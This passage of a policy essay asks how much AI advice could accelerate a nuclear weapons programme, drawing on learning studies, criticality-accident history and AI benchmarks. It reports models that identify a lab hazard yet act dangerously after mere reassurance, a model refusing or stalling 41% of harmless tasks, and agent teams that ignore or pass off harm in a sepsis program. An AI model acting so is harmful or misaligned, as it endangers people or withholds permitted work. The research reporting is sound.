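| Hard, one at a time because milk is scarce | 26 weeks | 208 weeks | 104 weeks | 104 weeks |
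| Hard, all versions started together | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | None |

When the dairy has to make one cheese at a time, advice halves the total time, however long a cycle lasts. It saves far more time on the hard cheese, but the dairy still needs two years, and even a perfect adviser couldn't get that below 26 weeks. With plenty of milk, the dairy could start all eight versions on the same day. Assuming one of them works and the dairy doesn't need to learn from one version before trying the next, advice would then save it from making four bad cheeses but wouldn't save any time.

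One-time stages also limit how much time advice can save. If the dairy must first spend a year building a cheese room, the fresh cheese takes 60 weeks without advice and 56 with it, a saving of about 7%.

Halving the number of attempts may be a modest assumption for some kinds of work. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses each experiment and machines carry it out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such laboratories save in searching for better materials. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median factor in the reviewed studies was 6, compared with 2 for the dairy's adviser.

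These laboratories only shorten trial and error, since they can find a better recipe without anyone learning how to find one. But they were most often compared with choosing experiments at random, which an experienced technician wouldn't do. Many of the comparisons also relied on old data instead of new experiments. And the speedup is measured in experiments rather than days, so it leaves out time spent waiting.

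### Failures that teach nothing

The dairy's adviser can halve the attempts only if a failed cheese gives a clue to what went wrong. Suppose there are 64 equally likely causes. If each failure lets the dairy rule out half the remaining causes, it will find the right one in six steps. If every failure looks the same, the dairy has to try the causes one by one, which takes 32.5 tries on average. An adviser who knows which causes are common could suggest a better order, but would have no other information to use.

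Random variation makes failures harder to interpret. As a rule of thumb, if results vary twice as much between attempts, detecting the same improvement takes about four times as many attempts. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes this problem in chip-making, where engineers learn largely by experiment. Data from five plants showed high random variation in all but the best. Engineers at a plant with less variation can learn more from the same experiment.

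A good adviser might tell the dairy to stop changing the recipe and find a better way to measure what is happening in the cheese. That could be the most useful advice, but the dairy would still have to get the instrument and learn to trust it.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Many studies of AI and learning don't test whether people have learned something or only perform better while they have the AI's help. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) gives the example of a meta-analysis of 69 studies that was meant to measure student learning. The gain it reported, 0.7 standard deviations, was in academic performance, which can rise without any lasting learning.

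The benefit of learning with AI can depend heavily on whether learners still have it when they are tested. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of people learning to program. Students taught with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those taught without it when they could use AI in the final test. When they couldn't, they scored 0.06 lower, which is effectively no difference. Only three of the ten studies allowed AI in the test, so the larger figure is less certain.

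In a programming trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, children aged 10 to 17 did 1.67 standard deviations better while they had AI, but no better on a test straight afterwards without it. AI help can even leave people worse off. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse than the other students in a later exam without it.

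Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after sessions of about 15 minutes. Adults solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers, and then everyone tried three problems alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%, but the exclusion rules may have left more weak participants in the AI group. When Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

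In the second experiment, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, similarly found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and worse than their earlier results with AI would have predicted.

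On average, however, AI seems to help people learn. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised trials that tested students unaided after they had studied with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The trials covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and languages. Only one, the dental trial in Wuhan, tested anything like a manual skill, and it did so in virtual reality.

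How students use the AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI but steered some towards using it as a tutor, for instance by having it withhold answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests. In Bastani's trial, a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions prevented the loss, but students who used it did only about as well in the exam as students who had no AI.

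The best result so far comes from courses that teachers redesigned themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics. They randomly assigned each class to introduce AI immediately or a term later. Instructors built the tools they thought would help, including practice tutors, simulations and characters for students to interview. Most made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. In exams without AI, students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in the classes that waited, though the true gain could plausibly be between 0.06 and 0.59.

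This is strong evidence that AI can be part of good teaching, but weaker evidence about a learner alone with a chatbot, because an instructor who redesigns a course may improve it in other ways too. The instructors also knew their subjects and what their students found difficult. A project that lacks experienced people would need such a tutor most but would have few people who could design it.

### Errors that teach

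Fewer failures can also mean less learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it was able to write the whole solution. The median programmer ran into one error with AI and three without it. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about four points lower.

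The gap was widest on debugging questions. The programmers without AI had run into many more errors caused by misunderstanding the library, and had to understand it to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Seven people asked the assistant only about concepts. They made many errors, fixed them without help and averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who had the AI write everything finished soonest but averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and an hour with a 2024 model can't show what happens over a year with a current one. Still, the result suggests that fewer failures don't prove that people are learning faster. An adviser can save someone time by stopping her from repeating a useless attempt, but if it fixes every fault for her, she may be unable to fix the next one herself.

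For a weapons programme, it may not matter much whether people can work unaided, because the programme could keep using the AI. A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, but not to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The loss of skill would matter when the model was wrong. Shen and Tamkin's AI users were weakest at finding faults, which is the skill people most need when a model confidently gives bad advice, as models often did in the Active Site trial.

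Trained people may lose less from relying on AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that suggests reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. The elite programmers may use AI to practise more rather than less. The contests may also select people who use it this way, since competitors have to work without AI.

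### How much time outsiders might lose

If AI speeds up only the repeated attempts, the share of a project's total time that it saves is:

S = p(1 − 1/a)

Here p is the share of the total time taken up by repeated attempts, and a is the acceleration factor. If repeated attempts take up 30% of a project, halving that time shortens the project by 15%, and cutting it by a factor of 6 shortens the project by 25%. Even an adviser that removed every failed attempt couldn't save more than 30%. The rest of the time goes to things like construction and deliveries, which advice on technique does little to speed up.

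Nobody outside governments seems to know what p is for a nuclear weapons programme. Most programmes have built their plants and designed their weapons at the same time, so finishing one part early may only mean a longer wait for another. The longer a programme has to wait for material, the less AI coaching will change its finishing date, unless failed attempts use up that material.

Governments already find skill hard to judge from outside. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misread Iraq's programme before 1991 because they expected it to start from the point other states had reached, when it was using a method from the 1940s. AI makes the problem harder because an agency now has to estimate both what a programme's staff know and how much they gain from a model. People who haven't used AI for a task may overestimate how much it helps. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had worked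 without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores a week later by an average of 25.5 percentage points. The actual gain was 3.9 points.

Outsiders also need time to notice a programme, agree on what they are seeing and decide what to do, and they spend much of that time waiting for inspections and negotiations. If a ten-year project finished 18 months early, outsiders who needed four years would still have plenty of time, but outsiders who needed nine would be too late.

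## Criticality accidents as evidence about safety judgment

People who handle plutonium or enriched uranium can't learn safety by trial and error, because a single criticality accident may kill them. They depend on what other people have already learned. An AI model could pass that knowledge on to anyone who asked if it consists of rules, but this would be much harder if it is a habit of care that colleagues maintain in one another.

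Experts had many of these accidents, so they are only partly evidence of what novices lack.

### Sixty accidents

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), written by American and Russian specialists and published by Los Alamos, is the fullest public record of these accidents. It describes 60 up to 1999, excluding those in large power reactors. Twenty-two happened in processing plants, where workers had to prevent any chain reaction and were usually not experts in the physics. The other 38 happened in experiments and research reactors, where the staff usually were experts and deliberately came close to a chain reaction.

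| Decade | Processing plants | Experiments and research reactors |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 0 | 5 |
| 1950s | 6 | 15 |
| 1960s | 11 | 13 |
| 1970s | 3 | 2 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 |
| 1990s | 2 | 1 |
| Date uncertain (about 1950) | 0 | 1 |

Nine people died in the plant accidents. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) puts the total death toll at 21, which leaves 12 deaths in experiments and research reactors. Knowing the physics didn't keep these experts safe, but their deaths don't show that they were more careless than plant workers. Their job took them closer to the danger, and nobody has counted how often each group worked without an accident.

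McLaughlin and colleagues examined the 22 plant accidents and concluded that each had several causes, the dominant one always being the "human element". None was caused by a safety specialist's miscalculation, and none by equipment failure alone. None involved physics that was new to science, although unexpected chemistry contributed to at least four.

Around 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were each having about one plant accident a year. From the late 1960s the rate fell to roughly one a decade. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the lessons of the early accidents, safer equipment, written standards and specialists whose only job was to prevent these accidents. The NCSD Education Committee's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), from the American Nuclear Society's criticality safety division, gives similar reasons and adds "a healthy questioning attitude". Lower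 production may also explain some of the fall, because most of the accidents happened when Cold War production was at its peak. Still, people can write down most of the improvements on these lists or build them into equipment.

Writing them down took a long time, however. Nineteen of the 60 accidents were Russian accidents that earlier editions of the review had left out. To get the details, the American authors questioned their Russian colleagues for hours in the evenings at one author's home and gave them only a meal in return. One man from Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant, came back two evenings later for another four hours. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, which people could easily share once their governments allowed it and somebody asked.

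### Workers nobody had warned

The earliest plant accident in the review happened at Mayak in 1953. Two operators with no training in criticality safety were moving plutonium solution when one noticed that it was behaving strangely and had become hot. Neither realised what had happened, and they carried on with their shift without telling anyone. Two days later one of them fell ill, and he eventually lost both legs. Investigators found that somebody had made an earlier transfer without recording it, so the operators had been relying on an incorrect log.

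Forty-six years later, on 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, made a similar mistake. They put too much enriched uranium together and started a chain reaction that continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the workers died, Hisashi Ouchi after 83 days and Masato Shinohara after about seven months. The authorities told some 310,000 people to stay indoors.

Nobody had properly taught the workers that their work could start a chain reaction. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Japanese and American official studies found that the company, JCO, had discounted the possibility of such an accident, and its officials admitted encouraging shortcuts to raise productivity. Sixto Almodovar, an American criticality specialist, called this "Titanic thinking", after the ship whose owners saw little need for lifeboats.

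Tokaimura is the best evidence that accidents show what novices lack, but these workers lacked explicit knowledge, which had been in print for decades and which a specialist could have explained in a few minutes. An explanation may not have been enough, because their employer had taught them that shortcuts were acceptable. McLaughlin and colleagues also think easier-to-use equipment might have prevented the accident.

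### Experts who knew the danger

Harry Daghlian was a 24-year-old physicist at Los Alamos who had helped prepare the plutonium core for the first nuclear test. According to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists Harry Daghlian*, on 21 August 1945 he was working alone at a remote site, doing an experiment by hand that brought plutonium close to a chain reaction. His instruments showed that he was about to bring it too close, but as he pulled back he dropped the piece he was holding. He died on 15 September.

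Daghlian understood the risk and had the information he needed from his instruments. His method was unsafe because one clumsy movement could be fatal. A colleague might have persuaded him to work differently, or at least not to work alone, but could hardly have caught the piece as it fell. The Nuclear Museum reports that the laboratory introduced stricter safety measures after his death.

They did not stop Louis Slotin, a Canadian physicist and friend of Daghlian who had spent many hours at his bedside. *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* (Zeilig, 2016) reports that the physicist Enrico Fermi warned Slotin he wouldn't last a year if he kept doing the experiment. Colleagues had developed a simple safety device after Daghlian's accident, but Slotin preferred to work without it. On 21 May 1946, he was showing the procedure to Alvin Graves, who was going to take over his job, with six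 other people in the room. A screwdriver slipped in his hand. He stopped the reaction at once by knocking the assembly apart, and died nine days later.

Raemer Schreiber, one of Slotin's colleagues, told Zeilig that Slotin knew a safer method, in which a slip would have done no harm, but apparently thought he could get by without it. Several people at the laboratory knew he gave these demonstrations, but according to Schreiber, they didn't find out how he did them until it was too late. Schreiber said that "after all, he was the expert in this work". Robert Brode, a physicist at Berkeley, wrote in 1946 that automatic safeguards were missing largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. Brode based this only on other people's comments, but it fits what Schreiber remembered.

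Wellerstein (2016), in *The blue flash*, describes the event as a loosely planned demonstration that Slotin fitted in around other work. He suggests that an audience, and perhaps less time than usual, made a mistake more likely, though he admits this is speculation. Patrick Cleary, a security guard assigned to protect the plutonium, was among those watching. He later wrote that he hadn't known what the material was. He fled when he saw the flash and heard somebody shout.

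The man who caused the accident knew as much about the danger as anyone alive, while another man in the room knew almost nothing about it. The first man's expertise may have contributed to the accident. He had done the procedure many times without harm, which could make a bad method feel safe, and his reputation made colleagues less likely to question him.

Los Alamos then stopped all hands-on experiments of this kind and began to run them by remote control, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). Its experts still had accidents, but distance protected them better than judgment had. The Los Alamos review lists eight more accidents in experiments there between 1949 and 1962. Hugh Paxton, who worked at the site in those years, writes in its foreword that operators were now a quarter of a mile away and came to no harm. At the laboratory's plutonium plant, where people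 still worked next to the equipment, an accident killed a worker, Cecil Kelley, in 1958.

### A photograph at Los Alamos

In August 2011, technicians in the Los Alamos plutonium building placed several pieces of plutonium much too close together on a table for a photograph they hoped would please their bosses. A supervisor came back from lunch, saw the danger and told a technician to move them apart. But the rules required everyone to leave at once, because a person's body can make a chain reaction more likely. A more senior official then let other people in the room keep working.

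No chain reaction occurred. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing on internal reports and interviews, says officials privately called the episode the building's most dangerous nuclear incident in years. The Energy Department concluded in a report that the staff had become "de-sensitized" to the risk. Nearly all the engineers responsible for preventing criticality accidents resigned, frustrated by sloppy work and by managers who they thought cared more about profit than safety.

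On 27 June 2013 the laboratory's director halted work with plutonium and similar materials in the building, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). An independent safety board counted 16 violations of the criticality rules in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013, according to an article republished by LASG, a New Mexico disarmament group. People may have been looking harder by then, so the higher rate in 2013 doesn't prove that the work was getting worse. Parts of the building stayed closed for nearly four years.

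The laboratory's criticality safety problems began well before the photograph. In 2006 the safety board said that the laboratory had ten criticality engineers and needed more than three times as many. A senior manager replied that the laboratory did not believe an accidental chain reaction was "credible", although such accidents had already killed three people at Los Alamos. The next year the laboratory set up a committee to fix its criticality problems, but in 2010 inspectors could find no record that it had met. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that in February 2017 the laboratory needed 27 fully qualified criticality engineers and had ten.

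Several of the internal reports found that nobody had told some workers the proper procedures. But keeping pieces of plutonium apart is about the most basic rule in the building, and the laboratory had specialists who understood the danger and said so. The laboratory failed to get the people who had to follow the rule every day to keep treating it as important, while managers were trying to earn bonuses for meeting production goals.

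### Rules that people can tell and care that a group must keep up

It is easy to supply a missing rule by writing it down, posting it and testing whether workers know it. The Mayak operators and the Tokaimura workers needed the rules first. Care is harder to supply because it depends on what colleagues do when someone breaks a rule. A new technician watches which shortcuts people object to and which they ignore, and adjusts her behaviour to match. This is part of what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

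Taking part in a group doesn't necessarily make people safer. A technician who joined the plutonium building in 2010 might have absorbed her colleagues' judgment perfectly and learned to be careless. The accident record therefore complicates the idea that experienced people have a protective skill that novices lack, because experienced people sometimes lose that skill or conclude after years without an accident that they don't need it.

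Pressure makes this worse. McLaughlin and colleagues blame one death partly on a supervisor who improvised because he was anxious to bring a process back within its limits before management noticed. They recommend that employers encourage people to report their own mistakes, and suggest that supervisors ask themselves, "When was the last time I saw the job being performed properly?" An American plant that had a fatal accident in 1964 had been open for 131 days without a visit from regulators.

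### What an AI adviser could do

A conversational AI that was available at any hour and had no production target could have helped the Tokaimura workers without knowing anything secret. It could have told them that enriched uranium can start a chain reaction, asked whether they were departing from the approved procedure, and told them to stop until a specialist had checked the plan. But the workers would have had to ask for its help, and people who don't know about a danger have little reason to ask about it.

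The model's answer would also have depended on what the operators reported. In 1965 another operator at Mayak noticed that a result was missing and telephoned the laboratory for it, as a careful worker should. The person who answered gave him the figure for a different batch, which was far too low, and an accident followed the next day. A model given that figure would probably have approved the work too. A model given the 1953 log could not have detected the unrecorded transfer, though it might have flagged that the operators' entries already broke two of the plant's rules.

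No public test seems to have measured AI advice on criticality safety. Researchers have tested models on ordinary laboratory hazards, and the older results were not reassuring. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and realistic scenarios from biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The best model answered about 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but none found more than 70% of the hazards in the scenarios. On average, the models covered 70% of the common hazards but only 53% of the problems caused by improper work, the most common kind in the record of criticality accidents. Even the best models were weaker on radiation than on most other subjects.

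Those models date from early 2025 or before. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in somewhat newer models, using pictures from a robot's cameras. GPT-5.2 scored 76% on multiple-choice questions but 54% when it had to identify the hazards and plan a safe response itself. People scored 92% and 87%, respectively. An adviser that does well only when someone lists the options is least useful to a worker who hasn't noticed the danger.

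The newest test, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), published on 24 November, also measures whether a model sticks to its advice. Six current models faced 11 tasks in laboratories and kitchens. Each instruction sounded harmless, but something in the scene made it dangerous. When a model refused, a scripted user pushed back, first by reassuring it, then by claiming authority, and finally by complaining about the cost. In the plainest chat version, where the models only had to say what a robot should do, they chose the dangerous action 14% of the time. When they controlled a simulated robot, the figure was 47%, and the whole increase came from the three open-weight models.

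In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that mixing two liquids would release a poisonous gas, mixed them, and planned to mention the gas in its report. When a model first refused and then gave way, about three-quarters of the time it did so after the first reassurance, which contained no new information about the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2 had at first refused in 116 of the 152 cases where it acted unsafely.

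The two GPT models never gave way, but they were too cautious. GPT-6 Astra left 41% of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished, often because it stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. Asking is sensible in a plutonium plant, where a delay does far less harm than an accident. But workers who get too many needless warnings may start to ignore them all, as the Los Alamos technicians seem to have done.

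SayDo is a small test in a simulated world. Alt ran the models with little time to reason, so they might do better in practice. They might also do worse, because the test always included the clue that revealed the hazard, and a real user might not mention it. A wrong answer would also be more serious than in the Active Site biology trial, where bad advice mostly wasted novices' time. A worker can't safely test a model's advice about criticality by trying it.

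A model's ability to resist pressure matters most with someone like Slotin, who would probably have told it, truthfully, that he had done the procedure many times and that nobody knew it better. A model that accepted this reassurance would not have helped him. Even if it had held firm, it would have been repeating Fermi's warning, and Slotin could have ended the conversation.

A model could do more if an employer made its approval a condition of starting work, or connected it to cameras and an alarm. With cameras, it might have detected the plutonium on the table before the supervisor came back from lunch. But managers would decide where to put the cameras, how sensitive to make the alarm and what to do when it sounded. If the engineers who resigned from Los Alamos were right that their managers weren't listening, those managers could have ignored a model's warnings too.

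## Design judgment held by a laboratory community

A new technician learns from colleagues which shortcuts people will tolerate. Weapons designers learned in much the same way when to worry about a weapon and when to leave it alone, which is harder. Harry Collins would call this kind of judgment collective tacit knowledge.

### How designers learned the job

Weapons designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it took about ten years to become a designer. Recruits usually had a doctorate in physics, but no university taught the job, so they worked under experienced designers until their colleagues trusted them with more responsibility. Even at the height of the Cold War, perhaps only fifty people had full design judgment.

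Weapon designers needed judgment most when deciding whether a small change mattered. No weapon in the stockpile exactly matches the one that worked in a test, because parts age, suppliers stop making things and factories change their methods. Nobody can write a complete rule for which differences can be ignored, because nobody can list them all in advance. Computer programs could estimate the effect of some changes, but designers then had to judge how far to trust the program. The people who restarted production of Fogbank, a warhead material, found that such questions are easy to get wrong.

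In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s, compares their nuclear tests to initiation rituals. A newcomer did a small part of the work for someone else's test, then took on more, and might eventually lead one. The laboratory could test only a few of its designers' ideas, and colleagues criticised each one hard before it was tested. The designer predicted the result, and the explosion showed everyone how accurate the prediction was. Newcomers earned a reputation this way, and senior people had to revise what they believed. The United States stopped testing in 1992, so later recruits had to learn in other ways.

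Much of this evidence comes from what designers said about themselves. Nobody seems to have checked whether a designer with ten years' experience made better decisions than one with five. Designers may also have spent some of those ten years waiting for a turn at a test. If so, the judgment took less time to learn than they thought.

### Knowing how to settle things with other specialists

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued in 2007 that this account overstates the designers' role. A weapon also depends on the developers who write simulation code, the engineers who turn a design into something people can build and handle, and many others. None of them could do all the others' jobs. They coordinate through what Sims calls **transactional knowledge**, knowing how to settle technical questions with people whose skills they don't share.

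One example is a group of designers and engineers who had to relearn how to compromise. Both sides still knew their own jobs, but they were out of practice at deciding who should give way when a designer asked for something awkward to build or an engineer asked for a change that might affect performance. An architect and a structural engineer face the same problem on their first building together. By their third, each has a fair idea of which of the other's demands are negotiable.

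If Sims is right, a laboratory could lose an ability while still employing all its specialists. MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention thesis depends on people retiring without successors, whereas transactional knowledge can lapse because people have stopped working together. But it may also be easier to recover. The people in Sims's example could relearn it by working together again. Companies that build aircraft or satellites need much the same give and take, so a new weapons programme could probably hire people who had practised it elsewhere.

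A conversational AI could explain to an engineer why designers tend to resist a certain kind of change, or restate a designer's request in an engineer's terms. It would have more trouble predicting what a particular designer will accept, which the engineer would learn by arguing with that designer a few times.

### Fluency without practice

Specialists can also acquire **interactional expertise** in one another's fields, which means learning to talk about a field as its members do without doing the work. Collins developed the idea with Robert Evans in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), and tested his own fluency after decades among gravitational-wave physicists. He and a physicist each answered seven questions about the field, and nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven of the readers couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

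Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran similar tests with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour. The colour-blind participants could usually pass as having normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch could not pass as having it, presumably because they hadn't spent their lives among people who do. Years of conversation seem to matter more than practice for this kind of fluency.

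Collins and Evans think large scientific projects depend on people learning about each other's work through conversation. For example, a physicist who builds mirrors for a detector has never written the software that analyses its data, and knows about it mainly from talking to the people who write it. Some of the coordination Sims describes may also depend on this kind of learning.

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argues that no machine will share a society's understanding until it takes part in that society as people do. On this view, a language model is not a perfect case of interactional expertise, even though it has learned from an enormous amount of talk and done none of the work. A community's standards keep changing, and members keep up because others correct their mistakes. A machine outside the community has only what people wrote down earlier. The physicists who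 declined to pursue a critique of their detectors used criteria that were almost all missing from that record.

The best argument against Collins is that AI models have now solved research problems. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and two colleagues had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. If research needs a community's unstated judgment, these models must have had enough of it, and they may have picked it up from the community's papers, reviews and forum posts.

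That reply works well for problems where anyone can check the answer. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, whatever its author finds interesting, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measured. Weapons designers often had to make decisions before they could check the results, and without nuclear tests they may never be able to. A fairer test of Collins's claim would require models to make choices whose results nobody can look up yet.

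### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by a Claude model, from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other.

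Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person made the same choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat guessing and no other model clearly did. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

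Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. Agreement was 68% among people who were strongly confident after discussion, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also required a large difference in scores. These researchers seem to have shared a judgment mainly about the clear cases.

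Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, far less than a senior weapons designer had in his field. They had only about six minutes to score each proposal before the discussions. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

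Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments, which is about as close as the test came to letting the models join the community. The examples helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to find crude patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Relying on such patterns seems to be what Collins would expect from an outsider.

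But the models made some of their mistakes because they considered how well each proposal answered its question, which the instructions told judges not to worry about. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and neither improvement required bringing the model into a community.

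### Choosing the next experiment

The laboratory decisions in LabBench, from the company Gamow Labs, are closer to a designer's work because someone had to commit time and materials to each one. Reilly and colleagues grouped the marking criteria by the kind of thinking they required. The five agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, but 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. Thirteen criteria concerned which experiment should come first, and no agent met any of them.

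In one case, a compound had caused a strong early reaction in cells that later died, but nobody had tested whether the reaction killed them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the hint "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," it met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. They tried hints on five decisions that every agent had got wrong, and Astra then got all five right.

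The hints came from people who already knew the answer, though, and Astra had only one try at each. Gamow Labs also offers to make such tasks for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap. Still, the example suggests that some expert judgment consists of knowing which familiar principle matters in a given situation. A junior designer might spend years learning when to apply a principle that a senior one could explain in a sentence.

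Something similar happens when models propose whole projects. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' problems and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals weakest relative to the human ones on chance of success. Proposals unlike anything in the human papers did worst. Reviewers may prefer ideas that resemble their own field's, but the results roughly fit someone who has learned to talk like a member of the field.

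Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a very different result in *TasteVal*, which tested models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or person proposed experiments, a separate AI ran them and reported back, and this repeated for up to 40 hours of computing time. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best expert on each problem. The experts needed about 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

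*TASTE* measures whether a model agrees with experts, while *TasteVal* measures whether its choices work. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback, so a poor choice did little harm and the model could learn from it. When a model can try things and see a score within hours, it seems to need much less of the community's judgment.

A new weapons programme would need to make choices that worked, whether or not Los Alamos would agree with them, and in that respect *TasteVal* is the more relevant test. But its conditions are much further from weapons work, where an experiment can take months and may give an ambiguous answer. The models' weaker results on LabBench are a better guide to such decisions, at least when nobody gives them the hint.

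### Teams of agents

Sims's criticism raises the question of whether a group of AI agents could do what a group of specialists does. A programme might use one agent for each specialty and let the agents make decisions together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

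Each team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and five points or less with two weaker models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models.

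Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they were less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. The table gives the sepsis task results for all five models. The last column is the share of each improvement that disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

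| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

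The explanation is plausible but not proved. Another Claude model had each program's results before it read the transcripts to decide what the agents had done. It had to support its decisions with quotations, which should have limited any bias. The link was also much weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one programming agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and allowing it to change anyone's code, worked better. This partly supports Sims, because a team of capable specialists had failed at the work that fell between their specialties. But the remedy was a few sentences of instruction. If that is typical, some of a laboratory's knowledge about coordination is relational rather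 than collective, and a good manager could write it down.

The comparison with a laboratory is limited. The programmers in the ordinary team couldn't message one another, and none of the agents had worked together before, so they had no history of compromise. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Naming a safety lead works when everyone can agree on who should decide. But designers and engineers who disagree about a weapon each know things the other doesn't, and putting one side in charge may just lead it to overrule the other when it shouldn't.

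### A community that doesn't publish

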